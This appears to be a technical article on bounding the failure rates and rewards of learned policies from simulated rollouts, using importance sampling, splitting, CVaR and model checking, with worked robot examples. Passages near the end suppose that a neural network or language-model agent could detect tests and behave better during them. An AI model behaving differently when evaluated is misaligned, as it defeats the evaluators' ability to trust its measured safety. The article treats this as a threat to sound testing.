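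## Rare failures and what an average hides

Even when the simulator and the reward are right, expected reward can be the wrong quantity to bound. Suppose a hospital delivery robot earns a reward of 0.95 on almost every run, but once in 10,000 runs it knocks someone over, which the hospital scores as −1,000. Its policy's expected reward is 0.9999 × 0.95 − 0.0001 × 1,000, or about 0.85.

If each rollout has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident, a test of 1,000 rollouts contains no accident with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. Every return is then 0.95, and the textbook interval, which is unsound, shrinks to that single point. Hoeffding's interval is valid, but with returns bounded between −1,000 and 1, its margin is about ±43, which is too wide to be useful.

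The value also depends heavily on the score for an accident, which nobody can set precisely. If an accident scores −10,000 instead of −1,000, the same policy is worth −0.05. A tester can avoid both problems by bounding the probability of an accident separately.

### The rule of three

If a policy fails with probability p, the chance of no failure in k independent rollouts is (1 − p)ᵏ, which is at most exp(−pk). This falls below 5% once pk exceeds ln 20, or about 3. After k clean rollouts, the tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that

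p ≤ 3/k

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. Raising the confidence to 99.9% takes 6.9 million, and a test planned to allow one failure at 95% confidence needs 4.7 million runs. No number of runs can bring the bound to zero, so showing that the failure rate is zero requires a proof.

For the delivery policy, 1,000 rollouts without an accident give an upper bound of 0.3% on the accident rate. If the tester knows that 0.95 and −1,000 are the only possible returns, the policy's value is at least about −2. This bound is far better than Hoeffding's but still doesn't justify approval. A test of 100,000 rollouts would contain about ten accidents. With exactly ten, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the rate is 17 in 100,000, and the policy's value is at least 0.78.

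Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that no trial participant had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them. Simulations need the same check, because if the program that flags accidents misses half of them, the bound doubles from 3/k to 6/k.

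### Searching for failures

When random simulation rarely produces a failure, a tester can search for one. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat this search as a planning problem. The system under test stays fixed, and a Monte Carlo tree search controls the randomness around it by choosing the simulator's random seeds. The search receives a bonus if the run ends in failure and a penalty based on how far the run was from failure if it does not. At each step it also receives the logarithm of the probability density of the random event it chose. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the densities, so the search favors likely failures. Without this term it would return far-fetched ones, such as a crash caused by an oncoming car swerving at the last moment.

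Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They searched 100 simulated two-aircraft encounters and found 18 near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the seconds before a pilot responded to the first instruction.

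The search picked the pilots' maneuvers to cause collisions, so the 18% does not measure collision risk. The search may also have missed possible collisions in the other 82 encounters, so they are not known to be safe. The risk estimates came from separate simulations. In one set of about six million encounters, near-collisions occurred at a rate of 1.74 per 10,000 with ACAS X and 2.18 with the system it was designed to replace.

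In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), the same kind of search found more failures than random simulation, and those failures were more severe and more likely. This makes the search good for debugging, and a single failure is enough to disprove a claim that a system never fails. But a search that finds no failures does not give an upper bound on the failure rate.

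### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* estimates the failure rate from a test in which failures are deliberately common. The tester draws situations from a distribution q that favors dangerous ones, instead of the real distribution p, and gives each failure in situation x the weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

If each failed rollout counts as its weight and each success counts as zero, the expected value of the average over all rollouts is the true failure rate, because oversampling a situation and shrinking its weight by the same factor cancel out.

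Suppose the robot's accidents happen only on wet floors, which occur in one run in 1,000, and a tenth of those runs end in an accident. The tester takes half of the rollouts from wet floors and half from normal conditions, so each wet-floor accident has a weight of about 0.002. In 1,000 rollouts there are about 50 accidents, and the estimated accident rate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, or one in 10,000. Ordinary simulation with the same number of rollouts would usually have produced no accidents.

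In practice the tester has to find out which situations are dangerous. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a neural network to predict failures from the starting situation. The finished agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the researchers used data from earlier stages of training, when the agents failed more often. The two tasks were driving a simulated car without hitting a wall and keeping a simulated humanoid standing. The researchers used the network's predictions both to search for a single failure and to estimate the failure rate by importance sampling.

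| Episodes needed | Driving, random | Driving, guided | Humanoid, random | Humanoid, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To find one failure (median of five agents) | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3, 95% of the time | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Random testing of the humanoid needed over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, which is more episodes than the agent's entire training used. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 never failed during random testing, so the test could not rank them.

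Estimating the failure rate took far more episodes than finding a failure because the estimate must account for every kind of failure. The method also assumes that the finished agent fails in ways similar to its earlier versions. If the network overlooks some dangerous situations, most estimates will be too low. Uesato and colleagues could confirm the humanoid's estimates only by running 20 million ordinary episodes.

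### When the estimate becomes a bound

An estimate of the failure rate can be right on average but too low in nearly every test. This happens when one kind of failure almost never appears in the sample but has a huge weight when it does. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves that the measured error can look small even when the rate is underestimated. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives an example with three separate regions of failure, where a method that adapts the sampling distribution q to the failures found so far tends to miss the third.

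Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, restore the guarantee by always taking a fixed share of the rollouts from the real distribution. This limits the weights. If the share is half, no weight exceeds W = 2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the failure rate is then at most

Z̄ + √( 2V ln(2/δ) / N ) + 7W ln(2/δ) / (3(N − 1))

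where Z̄ is the weighted estimate from N rollouts and V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes.

A test of this bound used a simulated drone that had to stay within a range of heights. After a million simulations, the bound on the failure rate was 0.0138 at 99.9999% confidence, compared with 0.0143 from ordinary simulation. The true rate was about 0.0137, or one run in 73, so failures in this test were not rare.

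For rare failures, the last term dominates. In the wet-floor example it is 0.017, so the guaranteed bound is 1.7%, which is worse than the 0.3% from 1,000 ordinary rollouts with no failures. A better formula could recover only part of the difference, because only about 500 of the rollouts were on dry floors. Even if none of those failed, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the dry-floor failure rate. Lowering that bound would require information about dry floors beyond what the rollouts provide.

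*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) assumes such knowledge, roughly that making conditions harsher never turns a failure into a success. One failure then implies failure under all harsher conditions, and the method can guarantee that it doesn't underestimate the failure rate. The assumption is doubtful for a learned policy, since a neural network may handle a very wet floor better than a slightly damp one.

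### Splitting

*Splitting* leaves the probabilities unchanged and copies runs that get closer to failure. The tester defines an *importance function*, which gives each state a higher score the more likely a failure is from there. If the failure is the robot falling down the stairs, the score might rise as the robot approaches them. When a run's score reaches a threshold, the simulator copies the run, and the copies continue with different random numbers. If a tenth of the runs at each stage reach the next threshold, and the fourth threshold is the fall itself, the estimated probability of a fall is (1/10)⁴, or one in 10,000. A few hundred runs per stage are enough to see some reach each threshold.

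The savings depend on the importance function and the thresholds. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) points out that earlier automatic methods work poorly when a failure depends on unlikely timing, because their importance functions ignore how long each timer has left to run.

The copies are not independent because they share a history, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to them directly. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) describes the usual confidence intervals for rare-event simulation as asymptotic, meaning that their coverage approaches the stated level only as the number of samples grows. A tester can repeat the procedure independently and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the resulting estimates, but the margin is far too wide for a rare event.

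### Quantiles

Other summaries of the return reveal different weaknesses. The table compares the robot's two routes with the accident-prone policy.

| Policy | Value | 5% quantile | Average of the worst 1% | Chance of a negative return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Lift | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Accident-prone | 0.85 | 0.95 | −9.1 | 1 in 10,000 |

The 5% *quantile* is the return that 95% of runs reach or exceed. It is more informative than the value when a user cares about ordinary setbacks, such as a slow lift. But it doesn't capture anything rarer than one run in 20, so the accident-prone policy looks best.

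A quantile is easy to bound. The chance that 59 rollouts all land above the 5% quantile is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The tester can therefore run 59 rollouts and state with 95% confidence that at least 95% of runs return no less than the lowest return observed. This works even if the return has no known limits. With 1,000 rollouts, the binomial distribution lets the tester make the same guarantee with the 39th-lowest return. The DKW band gives only the 12th-lowest, but it lets the tester choose the quantile after seeing the data.

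Vincent and colleagues recommend bounding the whole distribution because a policy with a good average may have a long tail of poor runs. They tested a slightly tighter band than DKW on five simulated robot tasks, computing 100 bands per task, each from 40 rollouts. Between 91% and 97% of the bands held, close to the intended 95%.

### Conditional value at risk

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of runs, so it reflects both the frequency and the severity of failures. In the worst 1% of the accident-prone policy's runs, one in 100 is an accident, which lowers the average for that 1% to −9.1. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) gives the example of a trader who wants to limit the size of losses as well as their probability.

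The DKW band provides a bound here too. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, state it for costs. For returns with a lower limit a, it becomes

CVaR ≥ (ε/α) × a + (1 − ε/α) × (average of the worst α − ε of the observed returns)

where ε = √(ln(1/δ)/2n). If α is no larger than ε, the only bound is a itself.

With 1,000 rollouts at 95% confidence, ε is 0.039. For the lift policy with a = 0, the bound on the worst 10% of runs is 0.51, although their true average is 0.84. For the worst 1%, the bound stays at 0 until the test has about 15,000 rollouts. CVaR describes a rare disaster better than the mean does, but it doesn't make the disaster easier to detect.

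In partially observed problems, an average can also hide danger within a single step. Suppose a robot believes there is a 5% chance that it is at the top of a staircase, where moving forward would cost 100. Moving forward anywhere else costs nothing. The expected cost is 5, but the average over the worst 10% of possible states is 50. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) uses the second kind of average as the cost of each step and leaves the rest of the planner unchanged.

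Sparse sampling then keeps its error bound, and the error from sampling future beliefs doesn't depend on α. The error from representing a belief by a finite number of particles is multiplied by 1/α only once, whereas an older approach, which applies CVaR to the future value at every step, multiplies the error by 1/α each time. The new method protects against uncertainty about the current state, but the total it computes does not bound the CVaR of the whole run's cost.

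### The probability of a violation

Sometimes a run is unacceptable if it exceeds a limit, for example by overloading a power line. A *chance constraint* requires the probability of such a run to stay below a stated level. For one fixed policy, the tester can bound this probability by counting violations and using Clopper-Pearson or the rule of three.

A limit on the expected cost can also enforce a chance constraint, but it is stricter than necessary. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative cost exceeds d in at most 15% of runs if its expected value is at most 0.15d. Limiting the expected cost to 0.15d excludes many policies that meet the 15% limit but have a higher average cost.

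*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) bounds the violation probability directly, for all policies in a class at once.

1. Add the remaining cost budget to the state. Round the initial budget down and every cost up, so that rounding can't hide a violation.
2. At the last step, the violation probability is 1 if the budget is overspent and 0 otherwise.
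3. Work backwards. The violation probability at each state is the average of the probabilities at the possible next states, each with its reduced budget.
4. Since the transition probabilities are unknown, sample every action in every state and build a confidence set for each. At every step, use the probabilities in the set that make a violation most likely.

For example, suppose a battery controller is allowed at most one overload in two hours, and each hour independently has a 10% chance of one. The probability of two overloads, which would exceed the limit, is then 1%. If the data show only that the hourly chance is at most 15%, the certified upper bound on this probability is 2.25%.

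If all the confidence sets contain the true probabilities, the bound holds for every policy in the class, including one chosen after seeing the data, so no union bound over policies is needed. The method requires a finite number of states, a known limit on how many next states an action can have, and a solver for the remaining optimization problem, which may be hard.

Lu and Yi tested the method on a battery in a simulated 14-bus power network, with a 15% limit on violations. With 1,500 samples per state and action, it produced a policy in 59 of 60 trials, and with 5,000 it found the best permitted policy every time. A method that limited the expected cost produced no policy with up to 10,000 samples. When given the true model, however, that method found a policy whose return was only 0.2% lower, so the main gain in this test was needing fewer samples.

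The certificate doesn't make rare violations cheap to rule out. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of samples per state and action is

1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)

where ε is the permitted loss of return and ρ is a safety margin below the violation limit. For a limit of one in 10,000, ρ can be at most 0.0001, and the second term exceeds 100 million. Certifying a single policy at that limit takes about 30,000 clean rollouts.

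## Certifying a learned policy

Existing mathematics is enough to certify a trained neural network. The tester needs a sound confidence bound on expected reward and an allowance for model error. The tester must also fix the policy and the test before seeing results, because many certificates fail when someone changes either one afterward.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the policy. This means saving the network's weights and everything else that affects its actions, such as image preprocessing, random action sampling and any safety filter.
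2. Write the test plan. It fixes the distribution of starting situations, the number of steps, the reward and its limits, the number of rollouts and the confidence level.
3. Run all the rollouts with fresh random numbers, from starting situations that played no part in training or in choosing the policy. A run that crashes or stops early stays in the sample.
4. Compute a sound lower bound from the returns.
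5. Subtract an allowance for model error.
6. Report the result with its confidence level and assumptions, including the source of the allowance.

Suppose training has produced a network that always sends the delivery robot to the lift. The tester wants to know the network's expected reward and how far it falls below that of the best possible policy. The 5% error allowance therefore has to cover both a lower bound and an upper bound, with 2.5% for each.

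| Quantity | Result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 1,000 fresh rollouts | 0.90 | |
| Lower bound on the value in the simulator | 0.857 | 97.5% |
| Lower bound on the value in the hospital | 0.808 | 97.5% |
| Upper bound on the optimal value in the simulator | 0.93 | 97.5% |
| Largest shortfall from the optimum in the simulator | 0.073 | 95% |

The third row assumes that the simulator's transition probabilities are within 0.001 of the real ones in total variation at every step. Over 50 steps, this error can lower the value by up to 0.049. If the tester estimated the 0.001 limit from data, the error allowance must also cover the chance that the estimate is wrong.

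If the hospital requires a value of 0.85, the network passes in the simulator, but the tester can't certify it for the hospital. Even a perfect estimate of 0.90 would leave only 0.851 after the allowance, so the tester would need about 1.3 million rollouts to confirm with Hoeffding's inequality that the network meets the requirement. Finding out where the simulator is wrong is a better remedy, because it can shrink the allowance.

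The upper bound in the fourth row comes from solving scenarios in hindsight, with a penalty for foresight. It exceeds the lower bound by 0.073, so further training could raise the network's value in this simulator by at most that much. Of this gap, 0.02 is the true shortfall, 0.043 is the sampling margin, and 0.01 is the looseness of the hindsight bound. In the hospital, the allowance for model error is added twice, so the shortfall could be as large as 0.171.

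### Why the network's size does not matter

Once the policy is frozen, each rollout draws a return from a fixed distribution. Hoeffding's inequality requires independent draws and known limits on the return, and neither depends on the number of weights or the training method. If the network has overfitted its training data, its returns in fresh rollouts will be lower, and so will the bound. The complexity of the policy class widens the margin only when the same rollouts are used both to choose the policy and to score it.

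In *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*, Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022) use the network only to choose actions, which turns the MDP into a Markov chain that ordinary statistical model checking can sample. They tested this on Racetrack, where a car on a grid must reach a goal line without hitting a wall, and each attempt to accelerate or brake fails 20% of the time. Each call to the network took 1 to 4 milliseconds. A hand-written controller needed more rollouts than the networks because its results varied more. Among the networks, half-trained ones needed the most rollouts because their results were the least consistent, whereas networks nearly always crash early in training and nearly always reach the goal once well trained.

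Bounds from methods that estimate a model from the data depend much more on the size of the problem than bounds from rollouts do. Schnitzer and colleagues compared rollout bounds with those from an earlier method, which estimates every transition probability and has to divide its error allowance among them. On a larger grid, the earlier method's bounds became much looser, while the rollout bounds stayed about as close to the true performance as before.

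A tester who treats the network as a black box learns only one number, which applies to one distribution of starting situations. The test doesn't show why the policy fails or what it would do in a state that no rollout reached, and the result doesn't carry over to a slightly different network.

Testing from many starting points recovers some of this information. Gros and colleagues estimated the chance of crashing or reaching the goal from every cell of a track, to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, and drew the results as a map. On the smallest track the chance of a crash was mostly below 0.1, but on two others it exceeded 0.5 over sizable areas. A network trained only from the starting line of a ring-shaped track had not learned to use the upper route. The confidence level applies to each cell separately, so on average up to 5% of the estimates on a map may be off by more than 0.01.

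They also raised the failure rate of the car's controls from 20% to 50%. Since Racetrack has an explicit model, they could compute the best achievable result exactly. The network came close to it only near the goal line. A tester with only a simulator would have to compare the network with an upper bound from hindsight instead.

### Training curves and test results

Researchers often report a learned policy's performance as a training curve, which plots the average return of recent training episodes. Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues show in *PyDSMC* (2025) that this curve can be misleading. Their tool applies statistical model checking to any simulator that uses Gymnasium, a common programming interface for reinforcement learning. They ran separate test episodes throughout training on benchmarks such as Racetrack and a simulated running robot, and the training curve lay mostly outside the confidence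 interval from the tests. In two individual training runs, the network at the curve's peak was also substantially worse than the best network from that run.

The curve is unreliable because the agent tries random actions during training in order to learn, each point averages only a few runs, and the network changes while those runs accumulate. Cases where the curve was good enough were found to be rare.

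The paper's results on eight benchmarks also show how easily a test can lose its guarantee. The tool uses textbook intervals unless the user asks for sound ones. For an agent crossing a grid with moving obstacles, the interval for the collision probability was [0.0, 0.0], and the tool accepted it as precise enough after 1,000 episodes. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. For a driving task, the paper gives the limits of the return as −100 and 150 but reports an average of 208.79. If the tool used those limits, its supposedly sound interval for that task has no guarantee.

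The Atari game Breakout was a better case. Possible scores range from 0 to 864, and the policy averaged 25.81 over 10,000 episodes. The DKW interval was [24.84, 37.54], so the lower bound was useful even though the maximum score is far above the average.

### Tests on robots and controllers

In 2024, Vincent and colleagues tested a physical robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. They ran it 50 times in each of two settings that were not in its training. With another red object in view, it succeeded 4 times, which gave a lower bound of 0.035 on its success rate at 95% confidence. With only objects of other colors in view, it succeeded 38 times, and the bound was 0.641. A user who needs a success rate of at least 60% could accept the robot in the second setting but not in the first.

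They also compared two robot policies, RT-2 and VC-1, using published results from three kinds of tests. They computed a lower bound for RT-2 and an upper bound for VC-1, each with 97.5% confidence, so that both hold together with 95% confidence. RT-2's lower bound was above VC-1's upper bound in all three kinds of tests. Unlike a test that only ranks the policies, this method also bounds each one's performance.

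Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, followed most of the procedure. Their network replaces a slow planner that solves an optimization problem at every step. A filter checks each plan the network proposes and switches to a safe backup plan if the proposal breaks a constraint or its cost is too high. They fixed the controller before drawing 3,000 new starting states for each policy. They gave every run two scores from 0 to 1, one for how often the filter applied the network's proposals and one for how much the total cost differed from the slow planner's. A failed run counted as a difference of 1. With a 5% error probability divided between the two bounds, Hoeffding's margin is 0.0248 for each.

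For a robot arm reaching into a shelf, they certified that the filter applies at least 94.3% of proposals on average and that the expected cost difference is at most 2.8%. Nearly all of the 2.8% is sampling margin, since the observed difference was about 0.3%. The 2.8% figure doesn't bound the distance from the optimum, because the slow planner doesn't always find the lowest-cost solution. The simulation used the same equations as the planner, so the certificate doesn't account for model error.

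The certificate covers the network and the filter together. Without the filter, the learned policies broke constraints in 0.6% to 7.0% of runs. On the arm, the backup plan alone did as well as the slow planner when it started from a good plan, so the small cost difference is weak evidence that the network performs well. In a more informative test, which used a deliberately poor starting plan, the backup plan alone had a cost 71% higher than the slow planner's, and adding the network reduced the excess to about 5%.

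### Policies from an outside vendor

GS and colleagues tested 12 policies, covering four training methods and three simulated robots, as a buyer would, without looking inside them. An episode counted as a failure if the robot didn't complete its task or used up its safety budget, and the buyer accepted a policy only if the upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%. They ran 10,000 episodes per setting and divided a 10% error allowance among the noise levels. The table shows four of the policies, tested without noise. TRPO and PPO are standard training methods, and the penalized version of TRPO also discourages safety violations during training.

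| Robot and training method | Task failures | Safety violations | Either | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | Fail |
| Ant, penalized TRPO | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | Pass |
| Car, PPO | 0.0% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 20.4% | Fail |
| Car, penalized TRPO | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | Fail |

Only two of the 12 policies passed. The last policy in the table failed less than 5% of the time in the test, but the tester could not rule out a true failure rate above 5%. GS and colleagues trained each network only once, so these results apply to the individual networks, not to the training methods.

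The other policy that passed steers a simple robot to a goal. It failed 2.9% of the time without noise. Adding 10% noise to its actions made almost no difference, but adding the same noise to both its actions and observations raised the failure rate to 68%. GS and colleagues call the set of conditions in which a policy passes its *operational design domain*. The statistical guarantee covers only the noise levels they tested, not the levels in between.

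The same episodes gave useless bounds on reward. One policy averaged 26.45, but the lower bound from Hoeffding's inequality was −273.54. A margin of 300 corresponds to a return range of about 20,000. The bound on failures was tight because failure is recorded as either 0 or 1. Clement and colleagues avoided such wide reward bounds by defining both measures on a scale from 0 to 1 before the test.

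### Disturbed observations

A grid of noise levels shows what happens under random noise, but an adversary could choose the worst disturbance instead. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, compute a lower bound that allows for this. They deliberately add random noise to everything the policy observes. A small shift by the adversary is then hard to distinguish from the noise. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a shift of total size ε moves the distribution of observations by a total variation distance of at most

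2Φ( ε / 2σ ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.05, which they used for a simulated spacecraft landing, a shift of 0.01 gives a distance of 0.08. A return between 0 and 1 can then fall by at most 0.08 on average. At a shift of 0.3 the distance is 0.997, and the bound is close to the lowest possible return, although their experiments go up to a shift of 1.

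Their actual bound is more general because it can also penalize returns that vary a lot. They tune the calculation on one set of rollouts and compute the bound on a separate, larger set, which avoids selection bias.

The derivation assumes that the adversary disturbs only the first observation, but Li and colleagues cite earlier work that reduces more general attacks on expected reward to this case. The limit ε still applies to the whole run, so small persistent errors reach it quickly. If a sensor is off by 0.01 at each of 100 steps, the total Euclidean shift is 0.1, and the distance rises to 0.68. The certificate covers only the policy with added noise, so the deployed system has to add the same noise.

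Training a policy to avoid risk raised its certified bound up to a point, after which more caution lowered it. In a machine maintenance problem, cautious policies repaired the machine earlier, so a misread sensor was less likely to change the decision. Extremely cautious policies wasted money on repairs.

### New tasks

A company that sells the robot to many hospitals needs to know how it will perform in the next one. Schnitzer and colleagues certify the policy by drawing tasks at random, running it many times on each and computing a lower bound on its value there. They then count how many of these bounds reach the required value. The result is the percentage of tasks on which the policy is good enough, with a confidence level for that percentage.

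Suppose the company tests the robot in 200 randomly drawn hospitals, with 1,000 rollouts in each, and requires a value of 0.80. Each hospital's lower bound is allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, as in the paper's experiments, so Hoeffding's margin is 0.068. If all 200 lower bounds reach 0.80, the paper's theorem guarantees with 99% confidence that the robot is good enough in about 93% of hospitals.

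A simpler argument gives a better result. A hospital passes if its lower bound reaches 0.80. A hospital where the robot isn't good enough has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing, so the share of hospitals where it is good enough is at most 0.01 percentage points below the pass rate. After 200 passes in 200 trials, the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the pass rate is 97.7%, so the lower bound on that share is also about 97.7%.

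The number of hospitals matters more here than the number of rollouts. With 20 hospitals, the same argument guarantees only 79% even if all of them pass, however many rollouts the company runs in each.

Schnitzer and colleagues tested their theorem on four families of tasks, including simulated animals with varying mass and size. They compared the certificates with estimates from 10 million runs per family, and the certified share never exceeded the estimated one. The bounds were tightest for policies that did well on nearly all tasks.

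### Certificates issued during learning

A system that has to learn while in use can't freeze its policy. For example, a program that learns from each patient changes its policy after every treatment, so there is never time for 1,000 fresh rollouts. Dann and colleagues compute their certificates from a learned model instead.

1. From all the transitions observed so far, build a set of plausible models.
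2. Find the policy with the highest value in the most favorable plausible model. This value is an upper bound on the optimal value, and the algorithm uses that policy in the next episode.
3. Compute the lowest value of the same policy in any plausible model. This is a lower bound on what it will earn on average.
4. Before the episode starts, report the resulting interval and the largest possible shortfall from the optimum.

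As in Lu and Yi's method, the algorithm can use the same data to choose and score the policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certificate it ever issues is true. To rule out certificates that are true but useless, such as "between 0 and the maximum", Dann and colleagues also require a limit on the sum of the reported shortfalls, or on how often they exceed any given threshold. Older guarantees limited the total loss during learning but did not identify which episodes went badly. One of Dann and colleagues' algorithms takes a patient's background into account, and its certificates can be wider for unusual patients.

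The method needs far more data than testing a frozen policy. For S states, A actions, H steps and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the number of episodes needed to certify a shortfall of at most ε is of order

SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε

With 100 states, four actions, 50 steps and a tolerance of 1 out of a possible 50, the formula gives about 5 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is the worst case, so real problems may need much less. The formula also requires a finite number of states, which rules out most networks that work from camera images. By comparison, estimating a frozen policy's value with a margin of 1 takes 3,745 rollouts at 95% confidence.

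### When the rollouts do not represent the conditions of use

The weakest premise in most certificates is that the rollouts are independent draws from the conditions of use. Repeated runs of one task violate this premise if the policy will face many tasks. Schnitzer and colleagues note that such runs are independent only given the task. Suppose a robot always succeeds in 90% of hospitals and always fails in the rest. A tester picks ten hospitals and runs the robot 100 times in each. With probability 35%, the robot succeeds in all ten, and the tester sees 1,000 successes in 1,000 runs. Treating the runs as independent then gives a lower bound of 99.7%, although the true success rate is 90%. Counting each hospital as a single trial gives a lower bound of 74%.

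Small changes in conditions can make a policy perform much worse. Vincent and colleagues changed only colors in five simulated robot tasks. The policies did much worse with a lime-green can on a beige floor and with a tan square part, but a blue cube made little difference. If the tester can limit how often new conditions occur, subtracting an allowance from the bound can account for them. For example, if at most 2% of deliveries will involve conditions outside the test distribution, subtracting 0.02 from the robot's bound is enough, because a return can't fall by more than 1.

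A network with new weights is a new policy and needs a new test, even if its average performance has improved. In the Racetrack study, Gros, Hermanns and colleagues found that 20,000 extra training episodes raised the overall chance of reaching the goal but lowered it to below 25% in an area near the start. If a vendor sends a hospital an update every month and the hospital tests each one at 95% confidence, the chance of at least one false bound in a year can reach 46%. Dividing the 5% allowed error equally among the 12 tests keeps that chance to at most 5% but raises the margin for 1,000 rollouts from 0.039 to 0.052.

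*Behavior that depends on the test.* Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and fully controlled emissions only during them. A neural network may also behave differently in tests, even if nobody intended it to, for example because simulated images look slightly different from real ones. Suppose a policy earns an average reward of 0.90 when it observes signs of a test and 0.50 otherwise. Every test will then support a bound near 0.90, and more rollouts will only move the bound closer to 0.90. The tester can try to remove the signs or score a random sample of real runs. Inspecting the network's internals might also reveal the difference, but a black-box test doesn't include that.

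### Language-model agents

An agent built on a large language model is also a policy, because it chooses its next action from the text it has seen. Its fixed parts are the model's weights, the instructions, the available tools and the sampling settings. The same bounds therefore apply to it, however large the model is. If an agent completes 300 tasks without a failure, and those tasks were drawn independently from the ones it will face, its failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. RT-2, the robot policy for which Vincent and colleagues computed a bound, is built on a vision-language model.

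Meeting the premises is harder. Experts often pick benchmark tasks by hand, so the tasks are not a random sample of what users will ask, and some answers may have been in the training data. Ten attempts at each of 30 tasks count as only 30 independent tasks, so if all the attempts succeed, the bound on the failure rate is 9.5% instead of the 1% that 300 independent tasks would give. A provider may also replace the model but keep its name, which voids the certificate without the tester's knowledge. A language model may recognize a test from clues in the task description that a robot's controller would never process. If another model grades the results, people need to check a random subset of the grades, as with a learned reward.

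## How sampled bounds compare with analytic verification

Rollouts treat the policy and the simulator as black boxes. A tester who has an explicit model can instead use *analytic verification*, which derives a policy's success rate or expected reward without sampling error. *Probabilistic model checking* calculates the exact value, *abstraction* bounds it for groups of states at once, and a *supermartingale certificate* is a function whose properties prove a bound.

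One small example works for all of them. A robot tries to dock with its charger. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, leaves the robot where it was with probability 0.15, and tips it over permanently with probability 0.05.

### Probabilistic model checking

Let x be the probability that the robot eventually docks. After one attempt it has docked, or it has tipped over, or it is back at the start with the same chance x as before. So

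x = 0.8 + 0.15x

and x = 0.8/0.85, or about 0.941. A tester with only a simulator could run 1,000 rollouts. If 941 of them succeed, the Clopper-Pearson interval at 95% confidence is [0.925, 0.955], which locates the answer to within about 0.015.

Expected rewards and costs work the same way. The expected number of attempts t satisfies t = 1 + 0.15t, so t is about 1.18. Sampling alone can't give an upper bound on this expected cost, because the number of attempts has no limit.

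In a larger model, the standard recursion for a policy's value gives one such equation per state. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) sets up these equations for a trained neural network that samples its actions from a probability distribution.

1. In the initial state, ask the network for the probability of each action.
2. Add every state that an action with a probability above zero can lead to, and repeat from there until no new states appear.
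3. For each transition, multiply the probability of the action by the probability that the action leads to the next state. An action that the network picks 30% of the time and that leads to a state 20% of the time contributes 0.06. If several actions lead to the same state, add up their contributions.
4. Pass the resulting Markov chain to Storm, a standard model checker, which solves the equations.

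The method only queries the network, so it works for networks of any size. However, the states and actions must be discrete, and the policy must choose each action based only on the current state.

Gross and Spieker tested it on simplified video games and a grid with moving obstacles. The table compares the result for the actual policy with two alternatives.

| Property | States | Time | Actual policy | Most likely actions only | Highest for any policy |
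|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crosses the road | 496 | 11 s | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 15,625 | 1,325 s | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 40,960 | 1,313 s | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The "most likely actions" column uses a shortcut from *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), which introduced an earlier tool connecting reinforcement learning to Storm. The shortcut assumes that the network always takes its most likely action. For Crazy Climber it gave a collision probability of 0, which is correct for that simplified policy but not for the one that would actually be used. The real policy is certain to collide eventually, presumably because its occasional unlikely moves add up over an unlimited run. The last column leaves out the network and gives a valid upper bound in every row, but these bounds are uninformative.

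Building the chain took nearly all of the time. Without the network, the tool built and checked the same 40,960 states of Crazy Climber in 0.4 seconds.

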